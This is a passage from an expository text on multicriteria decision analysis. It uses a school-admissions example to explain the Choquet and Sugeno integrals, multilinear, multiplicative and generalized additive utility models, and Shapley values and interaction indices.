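Grouping the calculation by criterion instead of by layer shows how much each score counts. Suppose a student's best mark is in mathematics, followed by literature and then physics. Mathematics gets the weight it has alone, 0.45. Literature gets what it adds to mathematics, 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, and physics gets what it adds to the other two, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. These weights add up to 1 and are the same for every student whose marks have that order. In general, a criterion's weight is the amount it adds to the capacity when it joins the criteria with higher scores.

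The Choquet integral is thus an ordinary weighted mean within each ordering, but different orderings generally have different weights. Three criteria have six orderings, and n criteria have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Scoring one option still takes only one sort and at most n group weights. Two of the school's six orderings explain the reversal:

| Subjects from highest mark to lowest | Weight of mathematics | Weight of physics | Weight of literature |
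|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, literature, physics | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Literature, physics, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With 18 in mathematics, two extra marks in literature are worth 0.9 and two in physics only 0.2. With 8 in mathematics, the same marks are worth 0.6 in literature and 1.2 in physics. (A student with equal marks in two subjects belongs to two orderings, and the weights of either give the same score.)

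The trade-off between physics and literature depends on where the mathematics mark ranks among the three, not on its absolute level. If two students have the same mathematics mark, but one has 12 in physics and 16 in literature while the other has 14 in both, the first leads by 0.7 for every mathematics mark from 16 to 20. The second leads by 0.6 for every mark from 0 to 12, and the two tie when the mathematics mark is 13.2. If a school preferred one student at a mathematics mark of 17 and the other at 19, the Choquet integral could not represent its preferences with any capacity. Mathematics is the best subject for both students at either mark, so its contribution cancels, as it would in an additive model.

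Because the formula is linear within an ordering, Timonin (2018), in *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets*, expects many of the conditions behind additive models to hold there. This linearity also limits which options the integral can rank first. Suppose three options score (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.2). None is at least as good as another on both criteria. If the first criterion has weight w, their overall scores are w, 0.5 and 0.2 + 0.5w. The third option can match the second only if w is at least 0.6, and it can match the first only if w is at most 0.4, so it never ranks first. As Herin notes, the Choquet integral can select options that a weighted mean never would, but there are still some undominated options it cannot select.

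### Interpolating between binary alternatives

With scores from 0 to 1, every option is a point in a cube with one dimension per criterion. The binary alternatives are the cube's corners, and the capacity gives each corner a value. The n! possible orderings of the scores divide the cube into n! simplices, one per ordering. Each simplex has n + 1 corners, so it is a triangle for two criteria and a tetrahedron for three. On each simplex, the Choquet integral is the only linear function that matches the capacity at the simplex's corners.

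Student A's marks become 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on this scale. These marks are a weighted average of four corners: a student who is perfect in everything (weight 0.5), one who is perfect in both sciences only (0.3), one who is perfect in mathematics only (0.1) and one who is unsatisfactory in everything (0.1). Averaging their values with the same weights gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.695, which is 13.9 out of 20.

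This construction comes from combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best subset of a finite set. László Lovász introduced it in *Submodular functions and convexity* (1983) to extend a function of subsets to a function of numerical scores. Ivan Singer then proved that the linear function on each simplex is unique, and Marichal identified the extension with the Choquet integral. Lovász's version is more general in that the value of a group may fall when a member joins. *Axiomatizations of Lovász extensions of pseudo-Boolean functions* (2010) describes a Choquet integral as a Lovász extension that never falls when a score rises and is 0 when all scores are 0.

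The ranking can depend on how the cube is filled in as well as on the group weights. With two criteria, the Choquet integral cuts the square along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Suppose an analyst kept the weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 1 but cut the square along the other diagonal. The balanced option (0.4, 0.4) would then lie in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its score would be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is below the specialists' unchanged score of 0.3.

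Grabisch and Labreuche defend the Choquet integral's division as simple because it uses as few corners as possible for each point and its formulas contain no constant terms. If the square is cut along the other diagonal, the upper triangle has the formula 0.7u₁ + 0.7u₂ − 0.4, which includes the constant −0.4. Multilinear utility instead multiplies scores, so all the corners contribute to the value at each point.

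### Adding and averaging scores

An option with the same score on every criterion gets that score overall, because its only layer has weight 1. Mathematicians call this idempotence. Any other option's overall score lies between its lowest and highest scores, because the weights within an ordering are never negative and add up to 1. Converting all marks from a scale of 20 to percentages converts the overall score in the same way, and adding a constant to every mark adds that constant to the overall score.

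If no two criteria are in opposite orders in two sets of scores, the Choquet integral of the sum of the sets equals the sum of their Choquet integrals, because the same weights apply to both sets and to their sum. This property is called comonotonic additivity. Marichal's survey *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) gives a finite version of a theorem by Schmeidler: a function of the scores is a Choquet integral exactly when it has this property, never falls when a score rises, and gives 1 to an option that scores 1 on every criterion. Weighted means are the only Choquet integrals for which the equality holds for every pair of score sets.

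Students A and B have opposite strengths, and their marks add up to 28 in every subject. A student with the average of their marks would have 14 in each subject and an overall score of 14. The average of A's and B's Choquet scores is 13.75, so the student with even marks scores 0.25 higher than that average.

Averaging two students' marks can also lower the score. A student with 18 in either mathematics or physics and 10 in the other two subjects gets 10 + 8 × 0.45 = 13.6. Averaging the marks of two such students, one strong in each science, gives 14 in both sciences and 10 in the third subject, which scores only 10 + 4 × 0.5 = 12. Because the school treats the sciences as redundant, an uneven pair of science marks scores higher than an even pair with the same total. That suits a school that wants students to be strong in one science, but it is odd for a school that wants students without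 weak points.

Lovász showed in 1983 that his extension of a set function is convex exactly when the function is submodular. For a Choquet integral, this means that if the capacity is submodular, the score of an average profile never exceeds the average of the profiles' scores. If it is supermodular, the score is never below that average. The school's capacity is neither submodular nor supermodular, so the effect of averaging depends on which subjects the profiles differ in.

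### When a better option gets a higher score

Decision analysts usually want a model to satisfy dominance, often called the Pareto principle. The Choquet integral always satisfies the weak form of this principle. An option that is at least as good as another on every criterion never gets a lower overall score, and an option that is better on every criterion gets a higher one. If the smallest improvement is 1 mark, the overall score rises by at least 1 mark.

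A stronger version requires a higher score even if the option is better on only one criterion and equal on the rest. The Choquet integral meets this condition exactly when every criterion adds a positive amount to every group it can join. All the weights within each ordering are then positive, so any improvement raises the score. If some criterion adds nothing to some group, two binary alternatives tie although one dominates the other. The school's capacity meets the condition, but some students gain little from a better physics mark. Physics adds 0.05 to mathematics, so when mathematics is the best subject and literature the worst, an extra physics mark raises the overall score by 0.05 marks.

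### Special cases and pass marks

Several familiar formulas are Choquet integrals with particular capacities. An additive capacity gives the weighted mean, because each criterion then has the same weight in every ordering. The integral equals the lowest score if only the full set of criteria has a positive weight, and the highest score if every non-empty set has weight 1.

When the weight of a group depends only on how many criteria it contains, the integral is an ordered weighted average, which Ronald Yager introduced in 1988. It attaches weights to positions in the sorted list of scores instead of to criteria. Suppose any single subject weighs 0.2, any two weigh 0.5 and all three weigh 1. The lowest mark then has a weight of 0.5, the middle one 0.3 and the highest 0.2. Student A would get 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 18 = 13.4, and so would a student with the same three marks in different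 subjects. The simple average is the only formula that is both an ordered weighted average and a weighted mean.

The examiner who accepts anyone who passes at least two of three tests also has a capacity that depends only on how many tests are in a group. Its Choquet integral is the median score, which is the highest pass mark at which the candidate would still pass two tests. More generally, when every group weight is 0 or 1, as in any pass-or-fail rule, the Choquet integral is the highest pass mark at which the option still satisfies the rule.

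This gives the school's scores a more concrete meaning. Its capacity is a mixture of five pass-or-fail rules, and the Choquet integral is linear in the capacity, so a mixture of capacities gives the same mixture of scores. The table lists the highest pass mark at which each student satisfies each rule:

| Rule | Share | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one subject | 0.3 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
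| At least one science | 0.15 | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| At least two subjects | 0.05 | 16 | 12 | 15 |
| Literature and at least one science | 0.4 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| All three subjects | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Weighted average | | 13.9 | 13.6 | 14.9 |

Student A scores highest or ties for highest under the top three rules but scores 5 marks lower than C under the rule with the largest share. An analyst could show a school this table and ask whether the rules and their shares look right. The school may find that easier to answer than a question about the weight of mathematics and literature together.

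### The Sugeno integral for ordinal scores

These calculations all depend on the size of the differences between scores, so they make little sense if the scores give only an order, such as poor, fair and good. The Sugeno integral avoids arithmetic by comparing each score with the weight of the group of criteria that score at least that high, keeping the smaller of the two, and then taking the largest of the results. Scores and group weights must share one scale, though it can be purely ordinal. On the scale from 0 to 1, student A gets the largest of min(0.5, 1), min(0.8, 0.5) and min(0.9, 0.45), which is 0.5. Student B gets 0.6 and C gets 0.75, so A drops from second place to last. The result is always one of the option's scores or one of the group weights, and Marichal describes it as a kind of weighted median. Even large improvements in a score may not change the result. Student A, for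 example, would still get 0.5 with perfect marks in mathematics. If all the group weights are 0 or 1, the Sugeno and Choquet integrals give the same result.

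## Multilinear, multiplicative and generalized additive utility functions

The Choquet integral is one way to extend the school's group weights to students with intermediate marks. Keeney and Raiffa's multilinear utility uses the same weights but requires an assumption about gambles, and it ranks the three students differently from the Choquet integral. Multiplicative utility is a special case of multilinear utility with a single constant for all interactions. Generalized additive utility has no group weights and allows any interaction within small groups of attributes.

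### Utility independence

Keeney and Raiffa studied decisions with uncertain outcomes, where a utility function must rank gambles as well as sure outcomes. The decision maker prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. This gives the scores between 0 and 1 a concrete meaning. For example, a mathematics mark of 14 has a utility of 0.7 if the school is indifferent between a sure 14 and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of 20 and a 0.3 chance of 0, with the other marks the same in both.

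An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles on it do not depend on the levels of the others, as long as those levels are the same in both gambles. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, describe this as preferential independence extended to uncertainty. Utility independence is the stronger condition, because a sure outcome is a gamble with one possible result.

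Utility independence still leaves room for interaction. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013, first published in 1995) gives an example in which a person assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. At any fixed level of wealth, they prefer the gamble with the higher chance of health, and the same holds for wealth at any fixed level of health. A gamble that gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4 has an expected utility of 2, while one that gives an even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5. Both gambles give a 1/2 chance of health and a 1/2 chance of wealth, so an additive utility function would rate them equally. This person prefers the second because health and wealth together are worth more than the sum of their separate utilities. Dividing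 the utilities by 5 gives a capacity with weights of 0.4 for health and 0.2 for wealth, and a pair coefficient of 0.4.

### The multilinear formula

Suppose each subject is utility independent of the other two, and marks divided by 20 are the utilities. Student A's scores are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Replacing the mathematics mark with a 0.9 chance of 20 and a 0.1 chance of 0 leaves the student's overall utility unchanged, whatever the other marks are. The same replacement works for physics and then for literature. The result is a gamble over eight imaginary students who have either 20 or 0 in each subject. A student with 20 in everything comes up with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, for example. The capacity already gives the utilities of all eight, so the overall utility is

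The multilinear utility function is U = Σ μ(A) × (product of uᵢ for criteria in A) × (product of 1 − uᵢ for the rest), where the sum is over all groups A of criteria.

For student A, this is 0.36 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.45 + 0.04 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.7185, leaving out the term for the student with 0 in everything.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen found a shorter form, which one gets by multiplying out the brackets:

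U = Σ m(A) × (product of uᵢ for criteria in A), with the sum over all groups A.

Herin and colleagues compare Owen's form with the Choquet integral. Both use the same Möbius coefficients, but Owen's form multiplies the scores in each group, whereas the Choquet integral takes the lowest one. In the school example, Owen's form is the same polynomial in M, P and L that gave the group weights, except that the three subject scores can now take any value from 0 to 1.

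A formula of this shape does not guarantee utility independence. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) also requires that the number multiplying each score never be negative. For physics, that number is 0.45 − 0.4M + 0.15L − 0.1ML. It is linear in each of the other two scores, so its minimum occurs where each is 0 or 1, and there it equals the amount that physics adds to a group. The requirement therefore holds exactly when the capacity is monotone, as it is with the school's weights.

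### A different ranking from the same weights

The two models put the students in different orders:

| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Choquet integral | Multilinear utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.680 | 0.767 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.745 | 0.791 |

Student C comes first in both models, but B overtakes A in the multilinear one. The main reason is the penalty of 0.4 for the overlap between the sciences. In the Choquet integral, the penalty applies to the lower science score, which lowers B's total by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In the multilinear model, it applies to the product of the two scores, which lowers B's total by only 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Student A's science scores are closer to 1, so their product is nearly as large as their minimum, and the deduction falls only from 0.32 to 0.288. The group weights alone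 therefore don't determine the ranking, and a school that agreed on them would still have to choose a model.

The Choquet integral and the multilinear utility are both the average weight of the group of subjects that a student passes when pass marks are drawn at random between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. For the Choquet integral, one pass mark applies to all three subjects, while for the multilinear utility, each subject has its own pass mark, drawn independently of the others.

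This also explains why multilinear utility is not idempotent. A student with 0.5 in every subject gets 0.5 from the Choquet integral. With separate pass marks, the student has an even chance of passing each subject, so all eight groups of subjects are equally likely and the multilinear utility is their average weight, 4.5 / 8 = 0.5625. This is not a defect in Keeney and Raiffa's theory, though it would be if a score of 0.5 meant the same degree of satisfaction in every subject and overall. A utility of 0.5 in physics describes only how a physics mark compares with a gamble on physics, so three such utilities need not give an overall utility of 0.5.

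Trade-offs also change differently in the multilinear model than in the Choquet integral. Take two students with the same mathematics mark, one with 12 in physics and 16 in literature and the other with 14 in both. In the multilinear model, the difference between the first student's score and the second's increases linearly with the mathematics mark, whereas in the Choquet integral it depends on how that mark ranks against the other two. With the school's weights, the difference is −0.0165 + 0.056M, where M is the mathematics mark divided by 20. This is positive for every mark above about 5.9, so the model favours the first student when both have 8 in mathematics, although the school prefers the second.

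Other weights fix this. The preference switches at a mathematics mark of 12 if the coefficients are 0.45 for mathematics, 0.45 for physics, 0.3 for literature, −0.225 for mathematics with physics, 0.025 for mathematics with literature and 0 for the other groups. The multilinear model can also represent a switch between 17 and 19, which no Choquet integral of these marks can. For example, the switch is at 18 if the coefficients are 0.28 for mathematics, 0.45 for physics, 0.27 for literature, −0.1 for mathematics with physics, 0.1 for mathematics with literature and 0 for the other groups.

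The Choquet integral, however, can represent some preferences that a multilinear model cannot. Grabisch and Labreuche's decision maker is indifferent between the two specialists, prefers the uneven option (0.2, 0.8) to either of them, and prefers the balanced option (0.4, 0.4) to the uneven one. In a multilinear model, indifference between the specialists means that both criteria have the same weight w. If m is the coefficient of the pair, the balanced option gets 0.8w + 0.16m and the uneven one gets w + 0.16m, because 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.8 are equal. The balanced option can therefore never score higher, so no multilinear utility of these scores fits the decision maker's preferences, while a Choquet integral does.

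An analyst can test which model suits a decision maker by asking about gambles. For a student with 10 in physics and 0 in literature, the analyst could compare a sure 10 in mathematics with an even chance of 0 or 20. The Choquet integral, used as a utility function with the school's weights, gives 0.25 for the sure mark and an average of 0.35 for the gamble. If the physics mark is also 0, it gives 0.225 for both. Preferences between gambles on mathematics thus depend on the physics mark, which violates utility independence. In the multilinear model, the sure mark and the gamble are equally good in both cases.

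### One constant for all interactions

Multilinear utility needs a weight for every group of criteria. A stronger condition, mutual utility independence, reduces this to one weight per criterion. It requires every group, as well as every single criterion, to be utility independent of the rest.

To see what this implies, divide the criteria into two groups. Let y be the utility of an option when the second group drops to its worst levels, and let z be its utility when the first group does so instead. Utility independence of the second group means that U = y + gz, where g depends only on the first group's levels. Utility independence of the first group means that U = z + hy, where h depends only on the second group's levels. Setting the two expressions equal gives

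(g − 1) / y = (h − 1) / z.

The left side does not change with the second group's levels, and the right side does not change with the first group's. Both must therefore equal a constant K, so U = y + z + Kyz, or

1 + KU = (1 + Ky)(1 + Kz).

Repeating the split until every criterion stands alone gives the multiplicative utility function:

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ),

where kᵢ is the weight of criterion i alone. K is the same throughout, because any two splits that separate criteria 1 and 2 must agree on options with all the other criteria at their worst levels. An option that is perfect on everything has a utility of 1, so

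1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂) … (1 + Kkₙ).

The single weights thus determine K. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the equation is 1 + K = (1 + 0.3K)²(1 + 0.2K). Multiplying out, cancelling and dividing by K leaves 0.018K² + 0.21K − 0.2 = 0, which has the solutions 0.885 and −12.55. The second solution is impossible, since it would give the first two criteria together a weight of −0.53. No value of K below −1 can produce a monotone capacity, and at most one of the remaining solutions is nonzero. Engel and Wellman (2014) use this result of Keeney and Raiffa's to interpret K in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*. If the single weights add up to 1, K is 0 and the utility function is additive.

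On binary alternatives, the multiplicative formula is a rule for combining group weights. For any two groups A and B with no criterion in common,

μ(A ∪ B) = μ(A) + μ(B) + Kμ(A)μ(B).

A capacity that follows this rule is a λ-measure, which Sugeno introduced with λ in place of K. In the example, the first two criteria together weigh 0.6 + 0.885 × 0.09 = 0.680, and either of them together with the third weighs 0.553. Ha and Haddawy show that, in the multiplicative form, the Möbius coefficient of a group of s criteria is Kˢ⁻¹ times the product of their single weights. In the example, the pairs have coefficients of 0.080, 0.053 and 0.053, and the triple has 0.014.

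In the multiplicative model, the interactions between pairs of criteria all have the same sign. In the presence of a group T, the interaction between criteria i and j is Kkᵢkⱼ(1 + Kμ(T)), and 1 + Kμ(T) is positive for every K above −1. Every pair is therefore synergistic if K is positive and redundant if K is negative, whichever other criteria the option satisfies. Engel and Wellman prove the equivalent result in the economic terms of complements and substitutes.

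This rules out the school's preferences, which combine redundancy between the sciences with synergy between literature and each science. The individual weights, 0.45 for each science and 0.3 for literature, add up to more than 1, so K must be negative, about −0.449. The multiplicative model then gives the two sciences together 0.81, although the school wants 0.5, and mathematics with literature 0.69 instead of 0.9.

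When outcomes are certain, the model is even less expressive. Like any product of positive terms, it ranks options exactly as some additive value model does, so no choice of weights can represent the students' reversal. The constant K matters for choices between gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of the best levels on both of two criteria or the worst levels on both, and another gives an even chance of the best level on only the first criterion or only the second. The first gamble's expected utility minus the second's is half of Kyz, so preferring the first gamble means that K is positive, and indifference means that the utility is additive.

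Interaction can also make expected scores on individual criteria misleading. Ha and Haddawy give an example in which the utility is the product of two scores. One plan leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The other leads to each of these with probability 1/4 and to (1/3, 1/3) with probability 1/2. The first plan has the higher expected score on both criteria, 1/2 against 5/12, but its expected utility is 0, against 1/18 for the second. Ha and Haddawy prove that a plan with higher expected scores on every criterion is at least as good overall if the utility is additive, or if it is multilinear and the scores are statistically independent under each plan. In project evaluations the scores are often not independent, since delays, costs and quality problems tend to occur together.

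### Sums over overlapping groups

Merging mathematics and physics into a single criterion makes the school's utility a function of two marks plus a function of the third. Generalized additive independence extends this idea by allowing the groups to overlap. If I₁, …, Iₘ are groups of attributes that together cover all of them, the utility is

U = f₁(levels on I₁) + f₂(levels on I₂) + … + fₘ(levels on Iₘ),

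where the functions can have any form. According to Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Peter Fishburn introduced the model under the name of interdependent value additivity, and Bacchus and Grove gave it its present one. Fishburn proved that the formula holds exactly when the decision maker is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each group. Correlations between attributes that share a group may matter, but no others do.

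Herin gives the example of someone choosing a holiday house. By the sea this person would rather have a pool than a sauna, and in the mountains the reverse. They like to be far from the neighbours in the mountains but in a busy area in the city. Two functions are enough, one for location and facilities and one for location and neighbours. Some of Herin's values are:

| Location | Pool | Sauna | Isolated | Close neighbours |
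|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| City | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| High mountains | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The utility of a house is the sum of one number from the facilities columns and one from the neighbours columns, so an isolated mountain house gets 2 with a sauna and 1.5 with a pool. As with the gourmet's wines, no capacity can represent these preferences, because whether a pool is preferred to a sauna depends on the location. The generalized additive model also needs no common scale, so no one has to judge whether a pool satisfies the facilities criterion as much as isolation satisfies the neighbours criterion.

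An analyst can also work out the model's structure from simpler judgements about which attributes interact, before asking for any numbers. Bacchus and Grove call two sets of attributes conditionally additively independent if utility is additive across them whenever the remaining attributes are fixed. For instance, once a house's location is fixed, the value of its facilities does not depend on the neighbours. They prove that a network can represent all the independences of this kind in any utility function. Two sets are conditionally independent exactly when every path between them passes through the remaining attributes. In the house example, location lies between facilities and neighbours. The network shows which groups of attributes need their own term in the sum.

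### Making the terms unique

Unlike additive models, generalized additive models have the weakness that many different sets of functions give the same utilities. If we add 1 to both facilities numbers for the mountains and subtract 1 from both neighbours numbers there, every house keeps its total, but the number for a pool in the mountains rises from 0.5 to 1.5, above the number for a pool by the sea. Braziunas and Boutilier describe this as utility flowing from one function to another through a shared attribute. The difference between pool and sauna in the mountains stays at 0.5, so comparisons within a location are unaffected, but comparisons between locations within one function mean nothing until the analyst adopts a convention for dividing up the shared part.

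One convention, Fishburn's construction, starts from a reference option. The first function is the utility of an option when all attributes outside the first group are at their reference levels. Each later function is defined in the same way for its own group, minus whatever the earlier functions already include. The functions therefore depend on the order of the groups. For example, the effect of location when facilities and neighbours are at their reference levels goes into the facilities function or the neighbours function, whichever comes first.

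Herin avoids this dependence on order by giving every subset of attributes its own term. The term for a subset is the utility with all other attributes at their reference levels, minus the terms for its proper subsets. This is the rule for Möbius coefficients, applied to actual levels instead of 0s and 1s. If the reference option scores 0 on every criterion, applying the rule to a Choquet integral gives its minimum form, and applying it to a multilinear utility gives Owen's form.

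Another convention, the ANOVA decomposition (short for analysis of variance), averages over the other attributes instead of fixing them. Each term must average to zero over each of its own attributes. The two conventions can describe the same utility very differently. Take U = u₁u₂, with both scores between 0 and 1. With a reference point of (0, 0), the single-criterion terms are zero and the whole utility is interaction. The ANOVA decomposition is

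U = 1/4 + (u₁/2 − 1/4) + (u₂/2 − 1/4) + (u₁ − 1/2)(u₂ − 1/2).

If the scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the variances of these terms add up to the variance of U, and the interaction term accounts for only one seventh of it. Anyone who says that two attributes interact strongly therefore needs to specify the convention, even when everyone agrees on the utility function.

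A unique decomposition may still be hard to interpret. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, consider U = x₂ + x₁x₃ + max(x₁, x₂), which never falls when an attribute improves. Fishburn's construction with reference point (0, 0, 0) can split it into 2x₂, x₁(x₃ + 1) and −min(x₁, x₂). The last term can fall when x₁ or x₂ improves, so a decision maker who saw it alone might think that improvement does harm. Grabisch and Labreuche prove that if each attribute has finitely many levels, each term involves at most two attributes, and a better level of one attribute is better whatever the others are, then some decomposition has only nonnegative terms that never fall when an attribute improves.

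### Assumptions and questions

| Model | Main assumption | Interactions it can represent | What the analyst must ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choquet integral | Scores on a common scale; layers add up | Synergy and redundancy in any group, with trade-offs that change with the order of the scores | Comparable scores and a weight for every group |
| Multilinear utility | Each attribute is utility independent of the rest | Synergy and redundancy in any group, with trade-offs that change gradually | Gambles on each attribute and a weight for every group |
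| Multiplicative utility | Every group is utility independent of the rest | All synergies or all redundancies | Gambles on each attribute and one weight for each |
| Generalized additive utility | Only the probabilities within each group matter | Any dependence within the chosen groups | Which attributes belong together, then gambles within each group |

For multilinear utility, the weight of a group is the probability that makes the decision maker indifferent between a binary alternative and a gamble between the best and worst options overall. Each question therefore involves levels on every attribute, and the number of questions grows quickly with the number of criteria. Decision makers who dislike gambles can compare the sizes of improvements instead. Herin and colleagues note that this requires a different assumption, weak difference independence, which means that the ordering of improvements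 on one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others.

Generalized additive models make the analyst's questions easier to answer. Braziunas and Boutilier show that, to value the levels within a group, an analyst needs to fix only the other attributes that share a group with its members, holding them at their reference levels. In the house example, the analyst can ask about combinations of location and facilities with the neighbours at a reference distance, without mentioning the number of rooms. This matters because, according to their *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), people can meaningfully compare options on no more than five or six attributes. The analyst needs questions about complete options only to put the functions on one scale. Two per group are enough, one for the best combination in the group and one for the worst, with every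 other attribute at its reference level. The questions are easier only if the groups are small. If a single group contains every attribute, the model is fully general, but the analyst has to ask about complete options every time.

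## Measuring importance and interaction: Shapley values and interaction indices

A capacity's table of group weights doesn't directly show how important one criterion is, or whether two criteria mostly strengthen or mostly duplicate each other. Analysts therefore summarise the capacity with averages. The Shapley value measures a criterion's importance, and the interaction index measures the synergy or redundancy between two criteria.

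### The importance of a criterion

The weight a criterion has on its own is a poor measure of its importance, because it reflects only options that do well on that criterion and no other. The two-out-of-three examiner gives each test a weight of 0 on its own, even though the tests alone determine the decision. At the school, literature has the smallest weight on its own, but failing it lowers a perfect student's score more than failing any other subject. A better measure has to include what a criterion adds to every combination of the other criteria.

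Lloyd Shapley proposed such a measure in 1953 as a way to divide a coalition's earnings among its players. Start from the empty group, add the criteria one at a time, and note how much the weight rises when criterion i joins. The Shapley value φ(i) is the average of this rise over all n! orders. The rise depends only on which criteria are already there, so the average can also run over groups:

φ(i) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [μ(T with i) − μ(T)], with the sum over all groups T that do not contain i.

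For the school, the six orders give these rises:

| Order of joining | Mathematics | Physics | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, literature | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics, literature, physics | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Physics, mathematics, literature | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Physics, literature, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Literature, mathematics, physics | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
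| Literature, physics, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.417 |

Möbius coefficients give a shorter calculation. Each group's coefficient is divided equally among its members:

φ(i) = Σ m(A) / |A|, with the sum over all groups A that contain i.

For mathematics, this is 0.45 − 0.4/2 + 0.15/2 − 0.1/3 = 0.292.

In *Behavioral Analysis of Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision Aid*, Marichal lists four requirements for a measure of importance, and only the Shapley value meets all four. The importance of a criterion must be linear in the group weights and must not depend on how the criteria are labelled. A criterion that never adds to the weight of any group must have importance 0, and the importances must add up to 1.

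The rises in each row of the table are also the weights that the Choquet integral uses when a student's marks, from highest to lowest, follow that row's order. If the marks are independent and uniformly distributed, all six orders are equally likely, so a criterion's Shapley value is its average weight in the score.

Some orders may be more common than others in real marks. If literature is every applicant's worst subject, only the first and third rows apply, and literature always has a weight of 0.5. If it is every applicant's best subject, its weight is 0.3 and each science averages 0.35. The Shapley value of 0.417 therefore describes the capacity, and literature's average weight in an actual pool of applicants can be quite different.

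The school began with weights in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2 and wanted each science to count for more than literature, but by the Shapley value each counts for less. A weighted mean with the three Shapley values as weights gives student C 14.7, A 14.1 and B 13.9, the same order as the Choquet integral. Much of C's improvement under the capacity thus comes from making literature more important. The school could reply that it cares more about science as a whole. Marichal's influence index measures how far a group of criteria can move the overall score, on average, when the other scores are random. It is 0.6 for the two sciences together, which supports this reply.

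To find which criterion is worth improving, an analyst needs a slightly different average. Grabisch and Labreuche define one by raising a criterion's score from a random level to a random higher one and averaging the gain in the overall score. The average is scaled so that it equals the criterion's weight when the model is a weighted mean. For the school's Choquet integral, it is 0.295 for each science and 0.42 for literature. These values are also the coefficients of the linear function that best approximates the integral over all possible marks.

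### The interaction between two criteria

Importance alone does not describe how criteria combine. In Grabisch and Roubens's example, one decision maker insists on both criteria and the other accepts either, yet each criterion has a Shapley value of 0.5 for both decision makers.

What tells them apart is the interaction between two criteria i and j in the presence of a group T,

μ(T with i and j) − μ(T with i) − μ(T with j) + μ(T).

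The interaction index that Murofushi and Soneda introduced in 1993 averages this second difference over all groups of other criteria:

I(ij) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [second difference for T], with the sum over all groups T that contain neither i nor j.

The factorials make every size of T count equally, and every group within a size as well. With three criteria, T is either empty or the third criterion, so the index is a simple average of two numbers:

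| Pair | Third subject at 0 | Third subject at 1 | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| Mathematics, literature | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Physics, literature | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The index lies between −1 and 1. In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal credit the index to Guillermo Owen, who defined it for pairs of players about twenty years before Murofushi and Soneda.

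Like the Shapley value, the index can be interpreted in terms of weights. Grabisch and Labreuche report Ivan Kojadinovic's result that it equals the change in one criterion's average weight when the other goes from worst to best. When physics is a student's worst subject, mathematics has a weight of 0.45 or 0.6, depending on where literature ranks, and the average is 0.525. When physics is the best subject, the weight is 0.05 or 0.1 and the average is 0.075, a change of −0.45. A school that doubts this value may find it easier to judge whether mathematics should count for so much less when physics is a student's best subject than when it is the worst.

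### Larger groups and the axioms

Grabisch extended the index to groups of any size. In terms of Möbius coefficients, his version is

I(S) = Σ m(A) / (|A| − |S| + 1), with the sum over all groups A that contain S.

For a single criterion this is the Shapley value, and for a pair it is Murofushi and Soneda's index. The school's science pair has an index of −0.4 − 0.1/2 = −0.45, and the index for all three subjects together equals their Möbius coefficient, −0.1. In the capacity with a bonus of 0.4 for satisfying all three criteria, every pair has a Möbius coefficient of 0 but an index of 0.2, because the index includes the cases in which the third criterion is satisfied.

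Fujimoto and colleagues warn that when a group of three or more has an index of 0, its members may still interact in pairs. The 0 means only that they do not all interact at once, on average. Together, the indices of all groups contain the same information as the capacity. For example, the Möbius coefficient of mathematics and physics is their index minus half the index of the triple: −0.45 + 0.05 = −0.4.

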